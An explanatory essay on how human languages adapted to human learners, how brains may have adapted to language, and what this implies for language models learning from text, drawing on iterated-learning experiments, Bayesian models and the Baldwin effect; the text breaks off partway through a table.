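# Human Language, the Human Brain and Language Models: What Follows from Learning a Language Shaped for Other Learners

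## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Children learn a language from the speech or signing around them, and later children learn from theirs. Over generations, forms that few children manage to pick up tend to disappear. The demands of language may in turn have changed human brains. Two-way change of this kind, in which each system alters the conditions the other must fit, is called co-adaptation.

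A language model is a system, usually a neural network, that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have one at their core. It acquires a language from an enormous body of writing that people produced for other people, and it played no part in the history that made the language learnable. An argument about the limits of such systems starts from that mismatch:

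1. Languages have adapted to human learners and users.
2. Human brains have adapted, to some degree, to language.
3. A language model shares neither history, and has to learn the language as people have left it.
4. A language model may therefore need more data than a person, generalise differently, or miss meaning that human readers supply for themselves.

No standard text sets out all four steps. The parts come from research on language evolution, linguists' disputes over language models and a few essays on AI. People who accept one part often reject another.

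The same starting point also supports nearly the opposite conclusion. Countless small children have learned languages and passed them on, despite having short memories and little data. A language that children can learn under these limits may be easy for any learner, and its vocabulary and patterns may reflect the structure of human concepts in a form that a statistical system can recover.

### How a language model learns

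Most of a language model's training consists of next-token prediction, repeated over trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software cuts a sentence such as "The soup is cold" into tokens, and the network receives them in order. After "The soup is", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, with some going to "cold", some to "hot" and "ready", and almost none to "Tuesday". If "cold" gets a probability of 0.2, the penalty is −log₂ 0.2, or about 2.3 bits. At 0.5, it would be 1 bit. The training procedure then shifts the network's internal numbers, called weights, slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller.

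Learning that "morning" often follows "Good" takes little more than a table of word pairs, as Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) point out in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* But a network that has to predict text on subjects as varied as recipes, feelings and scientific findings predicts better if it learns any regularity that lies behind the words.

Prediction is only the first stage of the usual training sequence, which Galke and Raviv (2024) outline in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*. After this pre-training, developers fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of instructions paired with suitable responses. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate different responses, a reward model learns to estimate their ratings, and the language model learns to produce responses that score well. Leading models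 in 2026 are also trained on images, and on rewards for solving tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code that has to run. "Text alone" is therefore an idealisation that fits pre-training on a written corpus, where the argument applies most cleanly. Images provide some connection between words and things, and ratings carry information about what people wanted from a response, so both weaken the claim that a model has only text to learn from.

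### Three questions about learning a language

People who ask whether a model has "learned a language" may be asking whether it has learned the language's forms, whether it has learned what those forms mean, or whether it learns either the way people do. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

Form is the observable signal of language, whether marks, sounds or strings of text. Someone who has learned the forms of English knows that "The soup is cold" is a sentence and "The soup are cold" is not. Testing a model for this takes some care, because the probability it gives a sentence depends on much besides grammar. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) note in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a higher probability than "The ancient crustaceans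 expired", because the words in the first are more common. Researchers therefore compare near-identical sentences. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. GPT-2 gave the right verb the higher probability in all but a few such cases. Futrell and Mahowald conclude from this and similar evidence that language models learn nontrivial linguistic structure.

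"Meaning" has several senses, and a claim that holds for one may fail for another. Reference is the relation between an expression and the thing in the world that it is about. When a diner says "The soup is cold," "the soup" refers to the soup in a particular bowl, and anyone who tastes it can check whether the sentence is true. Conceptual role is the part of a word's meaning that lies in its relations to other words and concepts. For example, cold is the opposite of hot, and soup is a food that most people want hot. Intended meaning is what a speaker wants a listener to understand on a given occasion. A diner who tells a waiter "The soup is cold" wants a hot bowl, but a cook who has been chilling gazpacho may use the same sentence to mean that lunch is ready.

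Reference and intended meaning seem to depend on grounding, a connection between words and something outside language, such as perception, action or a shared situation. Conceptual role depends on it less obviously, since many relations among words show up in how people use them together. Much of the disagreement over text-only learning depends on which of these senses of meaning a writer has in mind. That includes the debate Emily Bender and Alexander Koller started in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus.

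Whether models learn as people do is a separate question. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, argues that they do not, because their learning looks quite unlike the stages children pass through and takes vast amounts of data. That could be true without affecting the evidence about verbs. Futrell and Mahowald, replying to their critics in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), maintain that a system that learns differently from people still helps to show how language learning is possible.

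### Inductive bias

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another when the data allow both. Two learners with different biases can learn different languages from the same sentences. Suppose both hear "The soup is cold" and "Is the soup cold?", along with many similar pairs. One learner might conclude that questions are formed by moving the first "is" to the front, and the other that they are formed by moving the "is" of the main clause. The two rules give the same results for short sentences like these, but different results for "The soup that is on the stove is cold". Moving the first "is" there produces "Is the soup that on the stove is cold?", which no English speaker says.

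Bayesian models of learning give this a formal version, the prior, which is the probability a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing data. After seeing data, the learner's probability for a rule is proportional to

P(rule) × P(data | rule).

Both rules account for the short sentences equally well, so the right-hand factor is the same for each. The learner therefore ends with the same preference between the rules that it started with. More short sentences would not help the learner, which needs longer ones or a better prior.

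Every learner has such preferences. In *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, Chemla and Nefdt (2024) observe that a system without any would at best reproduce its training data. They cite an experiment that trained several kinds of network on the same ambiguous sample. Transformers, the design behind current language models, inferred hierarchical structure of the kind that the main-clause rule needs, while convolutional networks inferred linear order. Researchers can also build in a bias deliberately. *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026) describes a network into which researchers had distilled a formal theory of grammar. It then learned quickly and extrapolated well, both of which are difficult for standard networks. Language models therefore have an inductive bias, and the dispute is about how closely it matches the human one.

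### How far people and languages share a history

The claims about languages and brains involve two kinds of inheritance. Genetic evolution changes biology as some organisms leave more offspring than others. Cultural evolution changes learned behaviour, such as a language, as people copy it, use it and favour some variants over others. Arnon, Carmel and colleagues (2025), in *What enables human language?*, separate three timescales: a person learns a language over a lifetime, a community's language changes over generations, and the machinery for learning changes as the species evolves. Researchers study the changes over generations through iterated learning, in which each learner learns from an earlier learner's output and then produces the data for the next. Each learner has to reconstruct the whole language from a limited sample, called the transmission bottleneck.

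The argument's first step requires only that languages fit human learners, and schools that agree on little else accept this. Christiansen and Chater (2008), in *Language as shaped by the brain*, attribute the fit to cultural evolution under general limits of thought, memory and perception. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) comes from the nativist tradition, which holds that people are born with specific predispositions for language. It too describes all languages as shaped and restricted by human learning biases.

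The claim that brains adapted to language is less certain. In *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, Smith (2018) considers it likely that the cultural evolution of languages both follows and redirects the biological evolution of the capacities for learning them. In *The origins of language in teaching*, Laland (2016) proposes a similar loop, in which using symbols favoured minds that handled them efficiently, while learners favoured languages that were easy to learn. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon had argued for co-evolution in the 1990s. Christiansen and Chater, however, argue that brains could not have adapted to arbitrary rules of grammar, because languages change much faster than genes. In a later paper, *Language Acquisition Meets Language Evolution*, Chater and Christiansen (2010) leave room for adaptations to stable demands such as producing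 speech or remembering more.

The argument can hold despite their objection. Even if brains had never changed in response to language, languages would still have changed to suit brains, and a language model would still be learning a language shaped for other learners. Genetic change would only make the fit between brains and languages closer.

### A learner from outside

*The limitations of large language models for understanding human language and cognition* argues that studying a language model to learn about human language is like studying a hot-air balloon to learn about flight in animals, because natural and cultural selection produced human language, whereas engineers designed language models. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) argue similarly in *Learning to Learn a Language* that a child's prior expectations cover the bounded region in which human languages lie, while a language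 model "begins with no such prior" and has to infer every regularity from the corpus.

Galke and Raviv argue from the pressures that act on speakers. People have to make themselves understood, they save effort, and they forget. Pre-training rewards a model for completing text, not for communicating successfully. A longer message takes a network no effort, and human raters even push models towards long answers because these seem more helpful. A large network can also store irregularities that would overload a person's memory.

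Chemla and Nefdt compare the development of language models to natural selection, because laboratories have tried an enormous number of models and kept those that did well on language tests. On this view, the claim that a model shares neither history is slightly too strong, since current designs have adapted to human languages over a few decades of engineering. But languages have not adapted to models, since English took its present shape before any language model existed.

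The plainest consequence is the difference in data. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich compare the tens of millions of words behind a child's fluency with the tens of trillions used to train a modern model, about a million times as many. They attribute the whole gap to prior knowledge, which is probably too hasty. *The limitations of large language models for understanding human language and cognition* points out that children also get gesture, intonation, shared attention and a visible world, and that their total input may carry as much information as the model's text. On generalisation, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) cites models that easily learned some impossible languages, which are artificial languages with rules that linguists believe no human language could have.

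Missing meaning is harder to measure. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) lists kinds of information that text reliably underreports: exact quantities, events that happen at the same time, and private sensations. "The soup is cold" gives no temperature and relies on readers to remember how cold soup feels. *What Makes Language Processing Hard?*, an essay on designing AI systems, connects such gaps to the small bands in which early humans lived. Members of a band shared so much context that ambiguity saved effort and did little harm, but strangers who read one another's writing share much less. The essay attributes the persistence of ambiguity to slow evolution, which is doubtful because languages change quickly enough to have lost features that did serious harm. The essay also concedes that finding patterns in documents has turned out to be an extremely effective way to learn about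 the world.

### The opposite reading

Lupyan and colleagues start from that concession. They regard a vocabulary as a store of abstractions that earlier people worked out and later people learn easily. Very few people could invent number words, for example, yet children pick them up with the rest of the language, and people who lack them struggle to represent exact quantities even in a society that counts. On this account, a sufficiently powerful learner that has to predict text written with such a vocabulary will recover much of the conceptual and causal structure behind it. Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Emergent Communication*, describe the same process as coding. A society of people with bodies encodes its experience in language, and a language model decodes it, so the model would get that experience second-hand. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that models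 mimic the highly compressed picture of the world that people use. *Language and Thought* (2025) raises the possibility that languages are efficient partly because they are useful for inference as well as for communication.

These proposals are mostly theoretical. Lupyan and colleagues acknowledge that the direct test would be to systematically compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. They predict that the networks without language would struggle with analogies and with reasoning about other minds.

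The evidence that human languages are easy for other learners is more developed. Galke and Raviv report a study in which people, small recurrent networks and the large model GPT-3 all learned artificial languages. The languages differed in how compositional they were, meaning how regularly the meaning of an expression followed from its parts. All three kinds of learner generalised better from the more compositional languages.

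Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich start from a premise of the pessimistic argument, but their result supports the optimistic one. They trained a network only on sequences from randomly generated artificial processes, with a new process for every sequence and no text in any real language. They then froze its weights and had it predict Wikipedia in six languages, byte by byte. Guessing blindly among the 256 possible bytes gives a loss of 8 bits per byte. After a million bytes of context, the network's loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. A prior not learned from human language was enough to achieve this, although the researchers had chosen its settings for how well they carried over to natural language. Predicting bytes is also evidence only about the form of language.

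The disagreement is about which features of human learners have shaped languages. Scarce data and limited memory favour regular, reusable patterns, which help any system that generalises from a sample. But adaptations to preferences peculiar to human brains would help only learners that share those preferences. Chater and Christiansen argue that children guess correctly about language because it was shaped by earlier learners who guessed the same way. A network with different preferences would lack this advantage and need more data.

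## How languages come to fit the people who learn them

Most children have a good grasp of their native language before they can tie their shoes, although they hear only a partial and messy sample of it. Many linguists have explained this with a universal grammar, a set of inborn principles that all human languages share. They must then explain how the brain came to suit language so well. Christiansen and Chater instead ask why language suits the brain. They credit cultural evolution, which can change a language without anyone intending it. Speakers do coin words on purpose, but no English speaker decided that "going to", a phrase about movement, should mark the future.

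### Four sources of constraint

Christiansen and Chater sort the pressures on language into four groups, starting with thought. If thoughts are made of parts that people can recombine, a language whose sentences are built the same way will express them efficiently. Words also have to pick out categories that people can learn and find useful.

Perception and movement also limit the form a language can take. A speaker can make only one sound at a time, so a spoken message has to be a sequence. Listeners hold raw sound in memory very briefly and must interpret it as it arrives, whereas receivers for many engineered codes store large blocks of information before decoding them. Speech is also noisy and varies from speaker to speaker, which favours a small set of distinct sounds over a continuous scale.

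Limits on learning and processing affect the order of phrases. English speakers often move a long phrase to the end, as in "She left on the table the letter that her brother had sent from Lisbon". Japanese speakers tend to put long phrases before short ones. Because English verbs come early in the sentence and Japanese verbs come last, both habits reduce the load on memory.

The fourth group is pragmatic, meaning it concerns how listeners work out what a speaker intends. In "John likes him", "him" cannot be John. Supporters of universal grammar have treated rules like this as arbitrary and therefore inborn. The linguist Stephen Levinson proposed instead that "him" suggests someone else because a speaker who meant John would have said "himself", and that over time this suggestion became a rule. Chater and Christiansen add that in Old English the equivalent of "he saw him" could still mean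 that he saw himself. They also note that a golf commentator can say "Ernie found himself in a deep bunker" when only the ball is in the sand. Listeners must be using general knowledge to understand this, because no rule of syntax connects golfers with their golf balls.

These explanations are plausible, but the pressures often conflict. Regular forms are easier to learn, while worn-down, irregular forms of common words are easier to say. A linguist can therefore explain almost any feature after the fact by choosing the pressure that fits. A harder test is to run the process of transmission and see what kind of language results.

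### Iterated learning as an algorithm

Simon Kirby, a researcher on language evolution at Edinburgh, introduced the standard procedure in 2001. In its simplest form, each generation is a single learner:

1. Give the first learner a set of utterances, each paired with a meaning.
2. The learner chooses a language that could have produced them.
3. The learner uses this language to produce utterances for a new sample of meanings.
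4. Pass the new utterances to the next learner, and return to step 2.

*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) reviews two decades of this work. The early simulations used learners that differed greatly from one another, including neural networks and programs that induced explicit grammars. Researchers gave the first learner random pairings of signals and meanings, and compositional languages emerged anyway.

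The transmission bottleneck explains why. If every meaning has its own unrelated signal, a learner cannot reconstruct a pairing they never meet, so it disappears. A pattern needs only a few examples to survive. Someone who has met "cyan" and "pentagon" separately can picture a cyan pentagon without ever having read the phrase. Chance variation occasionally produces a small regularity, a learner extends it to new cases, and the next learner sees clearer evidence for it. Up to a point, compositional structure evolved faster when learners saw less data. In these simulations, the language gets its structure from the learner's limited evidence, which linguists have usually treated as an obstacle to a child learning a language.

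A sceptic could reply that the programmers had unknowingly built the structure into their learning algorithms. A neural network's learning biases are hard to specify exactly, so simulations alone could not settle the question. Models with Bayesian learners can settle it, because the prior makes the learners' biases explicit.

### What Bayesian learners do to a language

After seeing some data, a Bayesian learner assigns each possible language a probability, called the posterior. The learner then has to choose one language to speak. A sampler chooses at random in proportion to the posterior, so a language with a posterior of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being chosen. A maximiser always chooses the language with the highest posterior.

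Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved that a chain of samplers converges on the prior. The core of the proof is short. Suppose that in some generation the chance of a learner speaking language h equals its prior, P(h). The next learner meets data d with overall probability P(d), and then chooses h with probability P(d | h)P(h) / P(d). Adding up over all possible data, P(d) cancels:

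Σ P(d) × P(d | h)P(h) / P(d) = P(h) × Σ P(d | h) = P(h)

The last sum is 1 because it covers everything a speaker of h could produce. A chain that has reached the prior therefore stays there. A chain that starts elsewhere moves towards it, provided that learners can eventually get from any language to any other. The first speaker's language directly affects only the next learner's choice, whereas the prior affects every generation's.

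A small example shows the theorem at work. Suppose there are two languages, one regular and one irregular, with priors of 0.7 and 0.3. Each learner gets one observation, which matches the speaker's language with probability 0.65. An observation that looks regular raises the learner's probability for the regular language to

(0.7 × 0.65) / (0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35) ≈ 0.81.

The learner starts with a probability of 0.70 that the language is regular. Data that look regular raise it to about 0.81, and data that look irregular lower it to about 0.56. A regular speaker produces regular-looking data with probability 0.65, so a learner who samples a language from these updated probabilities chooses the regular one with probability 0.65 × 0.81 + 0.35 × 0.56, or about 0.723. If the speaker's language is irregular, the probability is about 0.646. A chain that begins with an irregular speaker therefore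 has a 0.646 chance of being regular after one generation and 0.696 after two, and the chance approaches the prior of 0.70 over later generations.

A maximiser, by contrast, chooses the regular language whatever it observes, because both posteriors are above one half. A preference of 70 to 30 therefore becomes a universal in a single generation. But this result depends on how reliable the observation is, as a second case with a match probability of 0.80 shows.

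| Learner | Chance that the observation matches | Regular after a regular speaker | Regular after an irregular speaker | Regular settles at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampler | 0.65 | 0.723 | 0.646 | 0.70 |
| Maximiser | 0.65 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sampler | 0.80 | 0.796 | 0.475 | 0.70 |
| Maximiser | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

At 0.80, one irregular-looking observation outweighs the prior. The maximiser then follows the evidence, so the two languages become equally common and the learners' preference has no effect on the result. Samplers end at 0.70 in both cases. Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017), in *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, therefore warn that the relationship between learners' biases and the structure of languages is not straightforward, even though weak biases can have strong effects.

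According to the theorem about samplers, languages end up matching the prior, so the size of the bottleneck should make no difference, yet it had been crucial in the earlier simulations. Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, traced the difference to maximising. Their model has four meanings, each assigned to one of four classes, much as verbs belong to conjugations. In a fully regular language, all four meanings take the same class. The prior favours each fully regular language over each fully irregular one by only about 1.7 to 1, and the four fully regular languages together have a prior probability of 2.3%.

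Iterated learning among maximisers changes this greatly. The fully regular languages end up with a combined probability of about 58% when each learner sees ten examples, 70% with six and 84% with three. A learner who sees three examples cannot have seen all four meanings, so they fill in the missing ones using the prior, which favours a class they have already met. Dowman and colleagues also found that the strength of the bias often has no effect on the outcome, which depends instead on how the bias ranks the languages. With no bias, no kind of language gains an advantage.

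The same model explains why irregular forms tend to be common ones. The ten most common English verbs, for example, all have irregular past tenses. When Dowman and colleagues made some meanings more frequent than others, irregular forms became concentrated among the frequent meanings, because nearly every learner encounters those forms and doesn't need to guess them.

It is unclear whether people are more like samplers or maximisers. Griffiths and Kalish point to many experiments in which people match their choices to probabilities, as samplers do, but also note that maximising gives a learner the best chance of getting the speaker's language right. Kirby reports that in most later models, which have varied population size, the structure of meanings and other factors, the final distribution reflects the prior without copying it exactly. That is enough to support the claim that languages come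 to fit their learners. It also means that we can't infer the strength of a human bias from the world's languages, since a property found in every language might result from a very weak preference.

### Chains of people

Researchers cannot observe people's priors directly, so they have run the procedure on volunteers. In an experiment in *Iterated Learning* (2007), people learned a function relating two quantities and passed it on. The chains converged on the learners' own biases, as the theory predicts.

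A drawing experiment that Kirby describes isolates the effect of memory. Each participant copied the previous participant's abstract drawing. Some could look at it while they drew, and others had to work from memory. Both sets of drawings changed over the generations, but only those drawn from memory became simpler. The researchers measured simplicity by compressing scans of the drawings and comparing file sizes. The bias toward simplicity was too small to detect in one copy but was clear by the end of a chain.

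*Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Kirby, Cornish and Smith, 2008) applied the method to language. Participants learned an "alien" language that described moving shapes. The 27 scenes combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement, and each was first labelled with a random string of syllables. A participant trained on about half the scenes and then had to label all 27. Those answers became the next participant's language. Each chain ran for ten generations, with four chains in each version of the experiment. National Geographic's *Language evolution witnessed in lab experiments* reports that 80 volunteers took part in total, and that the languages became easier to learn and more structured within ten generations. The participants did not intend these changes. University of Edinburgh's *The “alien language” experiment* describes a version with pictures of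 fruit, in which people were only trying to reproduce the language they had learned, but later participants could eventually understand sentences for pictures they had never seen.

In the first version, the languages became easy to learn largely by losing words. In one chain, a single word came to cover everything that moved sideways. Researchers call a language degenerate when one word covers every meaning. Such a language passes through any bottleneck because learners need only one example. It also counts as perfectly regular in the model with four classes. If the classes are conjugations, a fully regular language conjugates all its verbs the same way, but if they are words, it has only one word. A pure learning task doesn't penalize this, since nobody has to use the words to tell one scene from another.

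In the second version, Kirby and colleagues removed ambiguous labels before passing a language on. If several scenes in the training set had the same label, they kept only one of those scenes. Participants did not know about this. This time the languages kept their distinctions and became learnable by developing parts that stood for colour, shape and movement.

Deleting ambiguous labels was a stand-in for the needs of communication. In 2015 Kirby, Tamariz, Cornish and Smith instead had pairs of people learn a language and then use it to identify pictures for each other. In some chains a new pair took over each generation, and the languages became compositional. When the same pair kept playing, they communicated successfully but kept using words that were unrelated to one another, since no newcomer had to learn them. Structure developed when a language had to be both learnable for newcomers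 and useful for telling things apart.

An obvious weakness of these experiments is that the volunteers were adults who already spoke a compositional language and may have brought its habits with them. But those habits don't explain as easily why the same kind of people produced ambiguous, compositional or unsystematic languages in different versions of the experiment, depending on how they passed the languages on and used them.

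### New sign languages

Languages that began recently, among people with little access to an older one, avoid that weakness. The simplest case is homesign, the gestures that a deaf child develops in a hearing family that does not sign. Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues found that these children combine gestures in consistent orders, more systematically than their parents do. Some structure therefore appears within a single childhood, without generations of transmission.

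A language gains structure as new learners pick it up. In Nicaragua, deaf children with little exposure to any established language created a sign language in less than three decades. Christiansen and Chater describe a study by Ann Senghas and colleagues of how people there express complex motions, such as rolling down a slope. Hearing Spanish speakers used one gesture to show the manner and path together, while deaf signers tended to use two signs in sequence, one for the path and one for the manner. This tendency was strongest among those who had learned the language most recently. Splitting the event is slower, but it gives signers parts they can reuse for other motions, much as the laboratory languages developed separate pieces for colour and movement.

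Al-Sayyid Bedouin Sign Language developed in a village in the Negev desert where many people are born deaf. Within about 70 years it had a regular word order of subject, object, verb ("boy apple eat"). Neither the local Arabic nor Israeli Sign Language has this order, so the signers probably did not borrow it. Christiansen and Chater connect this regularity with simulations and experiments in which learners did better on languages with consistent word order.

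Other researchers have taken the rapid growth of structure in new languages as evidence for an inborn universal grammar, and these cases do not rule that out. They show that the structure reflects something learners bring with them, which may or may not be specific to language. They do not separate the effects of learning from those of use, because a growing community changes both who learns a language and how people use it.

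### Learning about nature and learning to coordinate

If languages fit their learners, children face an easier task than the problem of limited evidence suggests. Chater and Christiansen explain why by distinguishing two kinds of learning problem. In N-induction, the learner has to get something right about the natural world. A child learning to catch has to judge the ball's flight correctly, whatever other people believe about balls. In C-induction, the learner has to coordinate with other people. A nod means yes in northern Europe and no in Greece. Neither meaning is naturally correct, so the child only has to do what everyone else does. They compare the child learning about nature to a lone scientist, and the child learning a convention to a musician tuning to the rest of the orchestra.

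Coordinating with other people is far easier than predicting a natural process because the learner's own biases help. Suppose that a natural process has produced the numbers 1, 2, 3. The next number could be 4, but the process might also stay at 3, return to 2, or go on to 5 as in the Fibonacci sequence. Three numbers are too few to tell. If the task is to continue the sequence as other people would, the answer is obviously 4. The economist Thomas Schelling found the same effect when he asked people to choose a time and place to meet a stranger in New York without consulting each other. Many chose noon at Grand Central Station. People who are trying to guess alike therefore have a reasonable chance of meeting, whereas they would have almost no chance of guessing when and where an arbitrary event in the city will happen.

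Learning a language is mostly a problem of this second sort, since English is just what English speakers do. Christiansen and Chater compare it to a quiz show in which contestants only have to give the most popular answer. They liken the usual view of language learning to an unfair quiz show, in which contestants must find the correct answer from inadequate clues. A child's first guess tends to be right because earlier generations of children filled similar gaps in what they heard in similar ways, and their guesses became the language.

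This fit does not depend on whether the biases are inborn or learned, or on whether they are specific to language. But the biases do have to be shared, and people vary. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* reports that in chains of learners with different biases, the stronger biases tend to prevail, though indirectly. Someone with unusual biases would then have to learn a language that suits other people better.

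Chater and Christiansen do not discuss language models, but a model looks like an extreme case of this, since no earlier learner with its preferences helped to form the language. For a model, human language is therefore more like a fact of nature, which it has to discover from evidence. Chater and Christiansen remark that a child would find the rules for pronouns extraordinarily hard to learn if they came from the language of intelligent aliens, and a model learning human language is in a similar position to that child.

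However, a network's guesses will also be good where it shares human preferences, as it may for reusable patterns. A learner can also make up for a poor prior with data. Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of a prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a language, so the disadvantage of a poor prior can be quantified.

Suppose that, of the two languages in the earlier example, people speak the regular one. A human learner starts with odds of 7 to 3 in its favour, and an outsider with the opposite preference starts with odds of 3 to 7. Each observation that fits the regular language multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, and each one that fits the irregular language divides them by the same amount. The outsider needs about nine more observations, on average, to catch up. An outsider who began with odds of one in a million would need about 80. Even a very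 bad prior on one question therefore takes surprisingly few observations to correct, as long as it is not zero. But a learner has to settle thousands of such questions, many of which depend on rare constructions, so the extra observations add up.

### History and chance

Children everywhere learn with much the same brains, yet their languages differ greatly. The Indo-European languages diverged within about 10,000 years and now vary widely in word order, case endings and sounds. A critic can reasonably argue that inheritance and accident explain more of this variation than learning does. In 2011 Michael Dunn and colleagues found some statistical support for this objection when they traced word-order features through the family trees of four large language families. Most of the links between features held in some families but not in others. If the links came from universal limits on learning,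 they should have appeared in every family.

History can matter more in the theory of iterated learning than its main theorem suggests. Samplers converge on a distribution, so with priors of 0.7 and 0.3, three communities in ten should still speak the irregular language at any time. Convergence can also be very slow. If observations match the speaker's language 99.9% of the time, a chain of samplers in the earlier example takes about 145 generations to get halfway to that distribution. At 25 years a generation, that is more than 3,500 years, and the first speaker's language would matter a great deal during that time. Griffiths and Kalish also show that if learners never mistake one language for another, the starting language permanently determines the outcome.

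Chater and Christiansen accept that some changes may be impossible to reverse. Latin speakers could say "cantare habeo", roughly "I have something to sing". In Spanish this became "cantaré", "I will sing", where the old verb "have" remains only as an ending. Words often become endings in this way, and the reverse seldom happens. *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* makes a similar point with a model of how communities name colours, in which each language's history adds constraints that do not come from biology.

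Because of these historical differences, the same bias in learners can have different effects in different languages. English speakers put short phrases first and Japanese speakers put long ones first. The same limit on memory predicts both habits, given that the verb comes early in English and late in Japanese, but a survey of phrase order alone would find no universal. This helps to explain why Christiansen and Chater expect universals to be statistical tendencies, with exceptions. It answers only part of the objection, because it doesn't explain why the verb's position differs.

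Not every feature of a language suits its learners. Christiansen and Chater cite a study that asked children to act out sentences such as "the horse kicked the cow" with toy animals. Turkish children did very well at two, because regular endings in Turkish show who does what to whom. English and Italian children had caught up by about three. Children learning Serbo-Croatian, which marks some nouns with endings and relies on word order for others, had more trouble, but they learned eventually. This mixed system has probably lasted because a feature that only delays learners can persist for a very long time.

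A human brain gives a child little help in learning the parts of a language that arose by chance. No bias leads a child to expect that English speakers call a certain animal a "dog" or that the past tense of "go" is "went", so a child has to learn these facts from examples, just as a language model does.

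## How far human brains adapted to language

Languages change to suit the brains that learn them, and in *The Symbolic Species* (1997) the biological anthropologist Terrence Deacon argued that human brains also adapted to language. He saw language as the medium of symbolic thought, but thought that mastering a language already required some ability to think in symbols. He proposed that language and symbolic thought developed together. Simple uses of symbols favoured people whose brains handled symbols slightly better. Their descendants could support a richer language, which favoured further changes in the brain. Deacon thought that languages had done most of the adapting, because they change much faster than brains.

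Smith treats this as a case of cultural niche construction, in which a learned practice alters which genes are useful. Where people kept dairy animals, for example, genes for digesting milk in adulthood became an advantage and spread. Culture can also reduce the need for biological adaptation. People live in the Arctic with only modest adaptations of this kind because their technology protects them from the cold. Language could likewise have created a need for new abilities or made some inborn abilities unnecessary.

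### How a learned skill can become inborn

The mechanism that researchers usually propose is the Baldwin effect. According to *The Role of the Baldwin Effect in the Evolution of Human Musicality*, at least three scientists, including James Mark Baldwin, described it independently in the late nineteenth century. It works in four steps:

1. Some individuals learn a useful new skill, with effort.
2. The skill pays, so those who have it leave more offspring.
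3. Individuals differ genetically in how much experience they need to acquire it. Those who need less benefit sooner, so their genes spread.
4. After many generations, most individuals are born needing little experience, or none.

Selection can favour genes that make a skill easier to learn, although children don't inherit what their parents learned. A common illustration is hard skin, which forms where something rubs. If it prevents infection, individuals who form it after less rubbing do better, and eventually their descendants may develop it with hardly any. This works because the ground stays rough for thousands of generations. The skill must also be hard to learn, since otherwise an inherited head start would bring no benefit.

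### Rival accounts

Pinker and Bloom (1990), in *Natural language and natural selection*, argued that grammar evolved gradually by natural selection, as echolocation did in bats. Many rules of grammar look arbitrary, which Pinker and Bloom explained by speakers' need for a common standard. It can matter that everyone follows the same rule even if another would have worked as well. Pinker's *Language as an Adaptation to the Cognitive Niche* describes the language faculty as an adaptation for communicating in a way of life that depends on knowledge and cooperation. A model by Martin Nowak and colleagues, which Smith describes, gives this view some support. In the model, selection favoured learners who considered few enough languages for a population to agree on one, but enough that they could still learn what their neighbours spoke.

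Pinker and Bloom also compared language with vision, for which the brain has dedicated circuits. *The language faculty that wasn't* uses the same comparison to argue against them. Primate vision developed over tens of millions of years in a fairly stable visual world, whereas language has usually been thought to be only 100,000 to 200,000 years old.

In *How Could Language Have Evolved?*, Bolhuis, Tattersall, Noam Chomsky and colleagues (2014) propose a sudden change instead. They argue that the key innovation was a single operation, Merge, which joins two units into one. It can join "cold" and "soup" into {cold, soup}, and then join that with "ate" to make {ate, {cold, soup}}. Because Merge can apply to its own results, it can build structures of any size. Robert Berwick and Chomsky have inferred that something so simple must have come from a single mutation. On this account, people inherit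 something large and specific to language, but their brains did not adapt to languages, because the mutation came before languages did.

*Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* mathematically tests the idea that language arose from a single mutation, for a population of up to about 15,000. A mutation with a huge benefit is very likely to spread once it occurs, but it is much less likely to occur than several mutations with smaller benefits. The most probable history is therefore a moderate number of mutations with moderate effects. *Language evolution and complexity considerations* also rejects the inference that a simple operation must have come from a single mutation.

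Lieberman (2015), in *Language Did Not Spring Forth 100,000 Years Ago*, objects that language developed over millions of years from older abilities, mainly for communication. Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues (2015), in *Language*, reply that language is a computational system distinct from speech. The two sides are partly dating different things, since speech control could be very old and Merge recent.

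Arnon and colleagues favour the view that language reuses older abilities. They think no single cause can explain language, and they expect its parts to have separate histories, some going back hundreds of thousands of years or more. In their view, evolution modified and recombined these parts, as it did with the parts of the eye. People may have unusually strong "dendrophilia", a readiness to find tree-like structure in any kind of data. This ability would help with grammar without having evolved for it.

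### Genes and a moving target

The Baldwin effect takes many generations, and a language may change too quickly for it to occur. Chater, Reali and Christiansen (2009) tested this with simulations in *Restrictions on biological adaptation in language evolution*. In their model, each feature of a language has two possible values, such as verb before object or object before verb. For each feature, a learner has a gene that favours one of the values or is neutral. Learners guess each feature's value until they match the language, and faster learners have more offspring.

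A neutral learner guesses right half the time and so needs two attempts on average. A biased learner guesses the favoured value with probability 0.8, 0.95 or 1, depending on the version of the simulation.

| Probability of guessing the favoured value | Average attempts if the language has that value | Average attempts if it has the other value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (neutral) | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 5 |
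| 0.95 | 1.05 | 20 |
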